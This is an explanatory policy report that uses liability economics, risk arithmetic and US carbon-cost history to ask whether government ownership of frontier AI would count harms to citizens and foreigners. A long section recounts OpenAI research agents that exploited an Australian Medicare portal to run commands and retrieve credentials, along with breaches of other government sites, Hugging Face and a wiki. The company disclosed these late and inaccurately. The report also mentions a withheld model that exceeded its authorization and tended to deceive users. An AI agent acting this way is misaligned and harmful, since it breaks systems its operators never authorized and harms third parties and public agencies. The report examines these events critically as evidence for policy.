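# Which harms a government counts when it owns frontier AI, and which it ignores

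## Who bears a harm and who counts it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and private companies currently build most of it. Under nationalization, a government would take ownership or direct command of this work, which goes well beyond buying a minority of a company's shares. Supporters want this for security, public benefit or safety, and they want it more urgently as companies aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work.

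The safety case for public ownership starts with incentives. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns, and the rest of the damage falls on people it never had to consider. Some of those people are a government's citizens, so the government has a reason to consider them. But it has much less reason to consider foreigners, and it may value an advantage over rival states enough to take risks for it. Whether public ownership would make AI safer therefore depends on which harms a government counts and how much weight it gives them.

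### What a company stands to lose

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants courts to hold AI developers liable, used commuting as an example in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Someone choosing whether to drive or walk to work weighs the money, the time and the exercise, and will mostly choose well because these affect them directly. But other people breathe the exhaust fumes, so drivers will drive too much unless something makes them internalize that harm. People internalize a harm when they count it in their own decisions because they suffer it, pay for it or answer for it.

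Harms from AI fit this pattern. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gave the early examples of a biased pretrial assessment tool, which harms defendants more than the court that bought it, and a major accident, which could harm a large part of society that never dealt with the developer. People not yet born have even less recourse, since they cannot penalize anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts catastrophic risk in the same class, because developers collect the gains from frontier models but do not factor the harm from a possible catastrophe into their decisions about what to release and how fast to scale.

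Lawsuits are the usual way to make a company pay, but the company can pay out only what it has, and limited liability means that its shareholders can lose only what they put in. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company cannot lose more than its $100 million.

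In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes damage L. The socially best x minimizes x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimizes x + p(x)y instead. Such an injurer takes less care as y falls, and none when y is small enough.

Insurance does little to solve this problem. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that person would never have borne, and in the model a risk-neutral injurer buys no cover. A negligence rule works better than strict liability, under which injurers pay however careful they were. Under negligence, an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, which can make due care worthwhile even for someone whose assets fall somewhat short of the damage. But a court has to be able to say what due care is, and there is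 little agreement on that for frontier AI.

Whether the leading AI companies are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards, depends on the size of the damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a judgment of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but by May 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026), put it at $800 billion. A $20 billion judgment would be unlikely to bankrupt a company worth that much. However, Ball's own example was a cyberattack that does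 $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic's entire value would cover only 16% of that.

Liability fails when the harm is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer, and that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. Trout considers extinction risks commercially uninsurable, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the wider side effects of systems close to AGI may be too.

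Trout, however, thinks that the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that one company's safety research also benefits its competitors distort the big developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness does. This complicates the case for nationalization, because a change of owner is more certain to remove the ceiling on liability than to end racing or overconfidence.

### Where a harm can land

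Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, separates the losses of AI developers from the harm that third parties suffer, and examines how that harm crosses borders when liability law is mostly national. An Australian mayor considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a bribery scandal. The claim went no further, but it raised the question of which country's courts and law would apply. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm may be liable, but it is unclear whether the American developer is too.

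For the question of ownership, it helps to sort harms by the people they fall on.

| Where the harm lands | Example | What a company loses | What a state owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | A failed model wastes the money spent on training it | The whole loss | The whole loss, a small one for a large state |
| People at home | A faulty system brings down the national power grid | Damages, up to its assets | Its own citizens' lives and property |
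| People abroad | A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in another country | Damages, if the victims can find a court that will hear them | Little, beyond diplomatic trouble |
| Everyone | People lose control of an advanced AI system | Its assets, and the lives of its own staff | Its own citizens' lives, along with everyone else's |

The bottom row, worldwide harm, differs from the textbook externality, in which a polluter harms a third party but not itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race to AGI in which a disaster would harm every competitor alike. Even a state that completely ignored harm to foreigners would have reason to fear such a disaster.

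### The claim that states count more

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that companies "do not have to internalise externalities and risks", unlike a project run by a nation or a group of allies, and so may be less safe. Belfield gives no argument for this at that point, but there is a simple one. A government whose citizens die loses taxpayers and soldiers, and the survivors can vote it out. Its agencies may also already put a price on citizens' lives when they write safety rules, as American agencies do. Because these mechanisms all work through citizens, the claim is plausible for harm at home but much less so for harm abroad, and Belfield does not separate the two.

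Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) focuses on the benefits of public ownership. It argues that if investors decide the two companies are worth nothing, the United States should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control and keep their work in the public interest. That control would belong to American voters, so here too the public that counts is national.

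Governments also might not be careful even on their own citizens' behalf. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may have to trade safety measures against the progress of their own AI industries, particularly if they believe other countries are not taking similar measures. A government can count its citizens' deaths in full and still go ahead with development if it thinks falling behind would be worse.

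### A catastrophe that kills everyone

All of this fits into one rule. An owner proceeds with an AI project if

G + R > p(C + hD + fF)

On the left, G is the owner's gain and R is the rivalry gain, the value a state puts on staying ahead of, or not losing to, a rival state. On the right, p is the chance of catastrophe that the project adds, which is smaller if somebody else would cause the same catastrophe anyway. C is the owner's own loss, D is the loss to people at home and F is the loss to people abroad. C includes any damages a company expects to pay, and it cannot exceed what the company is worth. The home weight h runs from 0, for an owner that ignores its fellow citizens' losses, to 1, for an owner that counts them in full. The foreign weight f does the same for foreigners' losses, but it drops below 0 when the owner aims to harm an enemy.

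To compare deaths with dollars, American agencies use a "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death.

At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion counting only the 340 million Americans, and $82 quadrillion counting all 8.2 billion people in the world. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, the gain from going ahead is $100 billion, and the rivalry gain is zero. The highest chance of catastrophe each owner would accept is the gain divided by the loss that owner counts.

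| Owner | Loss it counts | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| Company (h = 0, f = 0) | $1 trillion | 10% |
| US government (h = 1, f = 0) | $3.4 quadrillion | about 1 in 34,000 |
| Owner that counts everyone (h = 1, f = 1) | $82 quadrillion | about 1 in 820,000 |

The company will accept a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody to gain $100 billion. This does not predict how a real company would behave, because the people running it would die too. But counting their deaths changes the result less than one might expect. If the managers also count 5,000 employees and three relatives of each, C rises by $200 billion and the highest risk the company will accept falls only from 10% to 8.3%.

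The example so far overstates how much stricter the government's limit is, because it assumes the government gains only what the company does. The company's gain is its profit. Its customers also benefit, from cheaper services or better medicine, but those benefits are externalities to the company, just as the harms are. A government that counts its citizens' losses will count their benefits too. If these benefits come to $10 trillion, the government's limit rises from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 340, which is still 34 times stricter than the company's.

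A gain of $10 trillion is about $29,400 for each American, or one 340th of $10 million. Population size does not affect this ratio, so an owner that counted everyone on Earth would also have a limit of 1 in 340 if each person gained $29,400. But if the gains stay in America and the owner counts every death in the world, its limit is about 1 in 8,200. Counting foreigners makes an owner more cautious because foreigners share the danger without sharing fully in the gains.

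The gains can also include lives saved. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found in 2024 that relatively large risks of killing everyone can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Jones (2025) calls this result surprising in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. The rule shows how it comes about, since a project that would save one American in a hundred from an early death adds $34 trillion to G and raises the limit to about 1.3%. Taking its citizens' interests seriously might therefore lead a government to risk the lives of 8 billion people who had no say.

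In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. At 5%, the company in the example would go ahead, but the US government would need benefits of $170 trillion, or about six years of American output, rather than $10 trillion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, found similar levels of worry. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. A catastrophe in that study need not kill everyone, so these figures can't be used directly in the example, but they are far above the 1 in 340 risk that the government would accept for $10 trillion.

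The example leaves out people not yet born. In Jones's model, adding one future generation the size of the present one triples the value at stake, which would tighten the first government limit to about 1 in 100,000. Discounting, by contrast, gives future losses and gains less weight. At 7% a year, a loss or gain ten years away counts for about half as much as the same one today.

Nobody knows p, either. An owner who thinks p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a hundred should act on the average, about one in 200, so uncertainty does not justify using the low figure. Owners will guess differently, and the one with the most optimistic guess is the most likely to go ahead. Trout lists this "winner's curse" among the problems of AI startups, but it could also affect a ministry.

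The price of a life is also less reliable for larger risks, because it is based on what people pay to avoid small ones, such as 1 in 34,000. At 1 in 340, people would probably want more than $29,400 each. If so, the government's true limit is tighter than the calculated one.

### What citizens' lives alone would justify

Under the same rule, a safety measure is worth buying if it costs less than the reduction in p multiplied by the losses the owner counts. In two calculations of this kind for the United States, counting only the lives of present citizens is enough to justify spending on safety.

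In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1%, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

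They then list measures, from prototype vaccines to research on AI safety, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they believe, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for a decade reduces it to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost even though the calculation counts only American lives. About 80% of the life-years saved, worth some $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today.

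The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's estimate is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like this one. They consider this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they do not derive it from anything. If the true reduction is half as large, the benefit falls to $323 billion, which is less than the measures cost. Their other assumptions are conservative, however: with the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a reduction of 0.025 percentage points would cover the cost.

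The result is also hard to use in an argument about AI, because AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemize, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The calculation supports the package as a whole, but it does not show that a government would know how to make AI safer with $400 billion.

Jones deals with AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. The model behind this has one decision-maker who divides income between consumption and safety, and the best division satisfies

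s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending on safety rises by 1%. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, s is about 1.8%, or roughly $500 billion a year for the United States.

That is the cautious version. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year for ten years. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, the best level averaged 8.1%.

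In a third of those runs, the right amount to spend was zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is more than 1. These are the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, the number of years before the danger arrives, and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of output. In the baseline they are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which gives 3. If the spending were five times less effective, or the risk ten times smaller, the product would fall below 1. Nobody has measured how effective spending on AI safety is. Jones lets it vary from useless to almost perfect, so the 8.1% reflects the value placed on a life more than what the money would achieve.

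Neither calculation describes what governments do. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States is seriously underspending on preventing catastrophes, which counts against the view that states internalize such harms. A government with a home weight of 1 would spend heavily on AI safety even if it didn't own an AI company. Officials may think the risks are smaller than Ord does, or they may give less weight to citizens' deaths that are improbable and likely to happen after they leave office. If they do discount those deaths, the h in the rule should be well below 1, and the government's limits are looser than 1 in 34,000 or 1 in 340.

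### When foreign lives change the decision

When a harm is worldwide, the weight a government gives to foreigners, f, often doesn't change its decision. Shulman and Thornley's measures are worth their cost even when f is zero, and counting foreigners only adds to the benefits. Likewise, a government that believes its project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and expects $10 trillion in domestic benefits will reject the project whether or not it cares about the rest of the world.

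The foreign weight starts to affect the decision when prevention costs more than its domestic benefit. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same 0.1 points. Under their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not fund it alone, but a coalition of countries that split the bill should. Under the same assumptions and value per life, the measure saves about $17 trillion worth of foreign lives. A foreign weight of 0.021 is therefore enough to justify the United States paying the full $1 trillion without a coalition.

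When all the harm falls abroad, D is zero, and whether the state is deterred depends on f, the weight it gives to foreign losses. Suppose that an AI system could kill a million people, none of them in the owner's country, and that the project again brings in $100 billion. The foreign loss is $10 trillion. A state with a foreign weight of 1 will accept up to a 1% chance of this, and a state with a weight of 0.1 will accept up to 10%. At 0.01 or below, a state will not be deterred even if the deaths are practically certain, unless it has something of its own to lose. A private company might be more careful than a state, because foreign victims could at least try to take its $1 trillion in court. If that threat were credible, the company would accept no more than a 10% chance. States can often claim immunity in foreign courts, and a verdict does not put them out of business.

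## A private company: OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The breach did little damage, all of it outside the United States, so it is a useful test of whether a private developer pays for small harms abroad. The report then turns to harms that no company could pay for.

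### Three months before Australia heard

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that they are supposed to answer from public sources. One question was how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model that received it was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. It found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through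 the public reporting page, without an account or password.

Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes much of OpenAI's own account. The agent ran commands, wrote files to the server, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's agents had also used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of Victoria's health department, and had obtained internal logs and settings from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

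OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI code, and OpenAI began searching its records of earlier training and testing for similar incidents. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

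OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). But the email was still wrong on a point that matters to a security team. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and 18 days later it said publicly that the model had retrieved some.

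Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on September 24, Australian time. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026). *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that by November he considered the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor".

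### What OpenAI paid

Australian government cybersecurity staff at Services Australia spent days confirming and closing the vulnerability, with analysts working overnight. The government then set up a taskforce and a review. OpenAI promised to support the country's cyber defences in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which may make up for some of the government's expense.

OpenAI did pay to fix its own systems. It cut off live internet access in the affected research environments, so that models now work from stored copies of web pages, and it expanded its monitoring. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff. OpenAI took these precautions only after the Hugging Face breach, although they do not seem to have been especially difficult or expensive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South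 Wales, made the same complaint in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), saying that a company can stop its agents from hacking other people's websites by disconnecting them from the internet. Live access presumably had some value for training, but OpenAI was evidently able to give it up.

OpenAI had not been fined by November 10. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. Seven weeks later, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, but Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information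 Age, thinks it fits AI agents badly. The offence requires intention or knowledge, and an agent can have neither in law because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to show that the company had the intention or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

American law had not made OpenAI pay for the more serious Hugging Face breach either. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California, but it is seeking a court order against further intrusions, not damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley asked why the ordinary rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", should not apply to AI developers.

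The breach affected the portal's users and the officials who ran it. OpenAI probably lost few customers as a result, because its subscribers had no particular reason to leave.

Reputation seems to have mattered most. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, and Australia has the land and renewable energy for more. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals after the breach, and the Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi called for a halt to new ones until Australia had suitable AI regulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his October 6 appearance before Australian lawmakers with an apology.

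So OpenAI faced consequences for harm abroad, but mostly because the harm became public and Australia had customers and data centre sites the company wanted. A poorer country with few customers and no such sites would have had much less to threaten it with.

### The incentive to keep quiet

Concern for its reputation can restrain a company only if the public learns what happened. Hugging Face announced its own breach, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI emailed Services Australia three days after Fortune's article. The bad press may have prompted the company to send the email sooner,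 though it was already reviewing past incidents.

Hiding a breach can cost a company less than admitting it. Suppose that admitting a breach costs $10 million in bad publicity, and that getting caught hiding one costs $50 million. Hiding it is then cheaper as long as the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Services Australia apparently knew nothing of the breach until it read OpenAI's email, so the chance may well have been lower than that. If concealment also carried a $200 million fine, hiding the breach would be cheaper only if the chance was below 4%.

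Australia intends to add such a fine. The government plans legislation for 2027 and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that fail to report incidents quickly, neglect their safety obligations or refuse independent checks of their models. It has not said how large the penalties would be. A law passed in 2027 would not normally apply to a breach in June 2026, so OpenAI is unlikely to be penalised under it for this one.

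The plans follow the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which made 18 recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model behaves harmfully and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor would not need to prove intent. It also resembles the negligence rule in Shavell's model. Courts would still have to decide what steps are reasonable, but after this case they could at least start with network restrictions and monitoring.

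OpenAI changed its behaviour before any of this became law. In early October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach. This time the company had alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). Kwon also told lawmakers that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. Until then, the company had set its own threshold for what to report. It had decided, for example, that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below that threshold because the data its agents obtained seemed to be public.

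The planned Australian standards would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. This would give Australia leverage over a company that it would not have over a foreign government's laboratory. If the United States owned the model and sold nothing in Australia, Australia would have no licence to withhold, and its officials would have to raise the matter with an ally that the country depends on for defence.

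### Ordinary accidents and rare disasters

Publicity and fines can make a company pay for a breach like this one because the company is worth far more than the damage. In Dean Ball's example of an $800 billion company and a $5 trillion cyberattack, the victims would bear more than $4 trillion of the loss even if the company paid out everything it was worth.

Insurance does not close the gap. Suppose the company in Ball's example has $20 billion of insurance, roughly Trout's upper limit, and a safety measure would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth 0.1% of what each party would lose in the attack.

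| Who loses | Loss in the attack | Value of the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Company's owners | $800 billion | $800 million |
| Victims who go unpaid | $4.18 trillion | $4.18 billion |

The measure is worth $5 billion in total. If it costs $2 billion, society should buy it, but the company will not, and the insurer has reason to cut the premium by at most $20 million. If a company's agents instead cause ordinary accidents, with $50 million of insured damage every year, an insurer can see the claims and will charge less to a company that prevents the accidents. This still depends on somebody making a claim, and the Medicare breach has not so far produced a bill for an insurer to pay.

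Competition creates a similar bias. Customers notice when an agent ignores its instructions or deletes their files, and they can switch to another company. But they cannot see whether a developer has lowered the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. A developer that spends $2 billion to do so has to charge more or earn less than its competitors.

One proposed remedy, "shared residual liability", would require other frontier AI companies to pay the damages that the responsible company could not. The scheme is needed only if a company could do more harm than its assets could cover.

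### Motives other than money

None of this proves that the people who run AI companies ignore catastrophe. A catastrophe would kill them too, but in the earlier example, counting their own lives and their families' lives changed the company's limit only slightly. Concern for strangers could change it much more.

Suppose the leaders of that $1 trillion company also count every stranger's life worldwide at one-thousandth of the usual $10 million. The loss they count rises to $83 trillion, and the highest risk they will accept falls from 10% to about 0.12%. If they count strangers at about 4% of the full value, they will accept only as much risk, for the same gain, as a government that counts every American fully and no foreigner at all. A little concern for everyone can therefore limit risk as much as full concern for one's own citizens, because the rest of the world has so many more people.

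This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on what the leaders believe about p, the chance of catastrophe that their own project adds. A founder who thinks a competitor would soon build the same system anyway will put p close to zero, so concern for strangers won't stop the project. A founder who thinks the competitor would be more reckless may conclude that going faster saves lives. Good motives can therefore lead to a race, and they are a poor substitute for having to pay.

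OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence of restraint. It announced the decision on September 28, the day it published its apology to Australia. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. Smalley and Greig also mention a tendency to deceive users. A firm indifferent to risk would not give up a product over a safety problem. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had spent the previous week answering for such an agent. The decision is better evidence that companies respond to visible failures than that they take potential catastrophes into account.

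Anthropic's case is harder to explain by commercial pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The motive is uncertain, because a company that cared only about profit might still want a reputation for caution, which helps with customers, regulators and recruits. But Anthropic's insistence on limits to the military use of its models also suggests that it will give up some money for its principles.

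The delay probably added very little safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and its competitors have not agreed to wait. Anthropic alone bears the losses from its restraint, while everyone in the world shares the benefit. That benefit is an externality as well, so a company will supply too little restraint even when its leaders mean well.

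A government that owned one laboratory would face the same difficulty with foreign laboratories. If it took over every frontier developer in its country, it could at least make them all wait, which no single company can do.

### Customers abroad

In one respect, a company may count harm to foreigners more than a government would. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. The share of revenue from abroad may differ, since many people pay nothing and businesses pay far more than consumers, but a company with so many foreign users cannot ignore harm in other countries.

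How much weight this gives to foreigners depends on how other customers react. Suppose an AI system causes an accident that kills 100 Australians, a loss of $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If only the victims' own subscriptions end, at $20 a month each, the company loses only $24,000 a year. If a million frightened subscribers leave for a year, it loses $240 million. It then has reason to count the deaths at 24% of their full value, a foreign weight of 0.24, even if no court awards damages. A government with a foreign weight of zero would not count the deaths at all.

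This protection is strongest for people in rich countries with many subscribers, and it depends on those subscribers hearing about the accident and having another company to switch to. People in countries where the model has few customers have almost no such influence over its owner, whether that owner is a private firm or a government.

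## Carbon damage: how the US government counted harm to foreigners

In one field, climate change, the American government has put a dollar value on harm to foreigners, even though they cannot vote in American elections and few of them can sue it. The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies used it to judge whether rules for cars, power plants and appliances were worth their cost. A tonne emitted in the United States does most of its damage abroad, so whoever calculates the figure has to decide whether to count that damage. This decision gives a rare official measure of the foreign weight, f.

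### How economists price a tonne

GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, explains the method. Analysts project population, economic growth and emissions, and then add one extra tonne of carbon dioxide to the projection. A computer model works out how much the extra tonne raises the temperature, and what the warming costs in each later year through poorer harvests, illness, floods and so on. The analysts discount these yearly losses to today's money and add them up. With the weights from the report's decision rule, the sum is

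social cost = Σ (hDₜ + fFₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Dₜ is the extra damage at home t years from now, Fₜ is the extra damage abroad, and r is the discount rate. Adding up every country's damage is equivalent to setting h and f to 1, and adding up only American damage is equivalent to setting f to 0, though no agency wrote h or f into the formula.

The discount rate matters a lot because the damage continues for centuries. A loss of $1,000 a hundred years from now is worth about $52 today if discounted at 3% a year, and about $1.15 at 7%.

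### From $50 to $7

From 2010 a group of federal agencies maintained a single estimate, for use across the government, of the worldwide damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow Circular A-4, the general 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which focuses on effects on American citizens and residents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then recalculated the estimate with the same economic models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the old and new estimates at a 3% discount rate in 2018 dollars. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the estimated damage fell from $50 to $7.

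The government had therefore stopped counting $43 of every $50 of damage, or 86%. The official value of a tonne can be written as $7 + f × $43, where f is the weight given to harm to foreigners. The government changed f from 1 to 0.

The 86% is uncertain because economists disagree about how much of the damage falls on the United States. The federal group put the US share at 7% to 23%. In 2009 the agency that regulates car safety used a figure of $2 for domestic damage out of $33 worldwide, or 6%. Depending on the estimate, counting only domestic damage leaves out 77% to 94% of the harm.

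The administration also began to use a 7% discount rate alongside the 3% one. Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, gives the resulting range as $1 to $7. Excluding harm to foreigners therefore cut the estimate from $50 to $7, and the higher discount rate cut it to $1 by giving much less weight to harm to people in the future.

Even the $50 figure valued foreign and American deaths differently. Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, points out that two of the three models behind it valued lives by a country's average income. That came to about $4.7 million for a Canadian and $90,000 for an Indian, when agencies were using about $9 million for an American. The foreign weight was therefore 1 for a dollar of damage, but about 0.5 for a Canadian life and 0.01 for an Indian life. The usual defence is that poorer people would pay less to avoid a risk. That is true,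 but what people would pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want to live.

### The end of the official figure

The Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage, starting with an interim value of $51, according to E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon*. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) then raised the value to $190 at a 2% discount rate, and gave $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. The increase from $51 to $190 came from a lower discount rate and newer models. Both figures count worldwide damage, so the increase isn't evidence of more concern for foreigners.

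| Period | Official value of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Whose damage it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2017 | about $50 | Everyone's |
| 2017 to 2021 | $1 to $7 | Americans' |
| 2021 to 2023 | $51 | Everyone's |
| 2023 to 2025 | about $190 at EPA | Everyone's |
| From 2025 | None | Nobody's in dollars |

President Trump withdrew the federal estimates of carbon damage on the first day of his second term. In May 2025 the acting head of the White House's regulatory office told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a law plainly requires, to look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more, and to put no dollar value on the damage because the uncertainties are too great (Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*).

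The 2025 change went further than the 2017 one. In Trump's first term, Americans' losses from climate change still counted in full, at least on paper. Since 2025 those losses have had no dollar value either, so a cost-benefit table includes what a rule costs American companies but assigns no value to the warming it would spare their customers. The case for a national owner of frontier AI depends on a government counting its own citizens' losses, and the US government used a memo to stop counting their losses from climate change.

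Some economists welcome the end of the figure. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, written by an economist who had worked on the Biden estimate, argues that nobody can predict damage centuries ahead, and that reasonable changes in the assumptions can produce almost any number. The European Union regulates emissions strictly without such a figure, and Britain replaced its own in 2009 with one based on its climate targets. A government can therefore give climate damage weight without putting a dollar value on it. But the article says the administration is dismantling climate protections because the damage is hard to measure, and calls this illogical.

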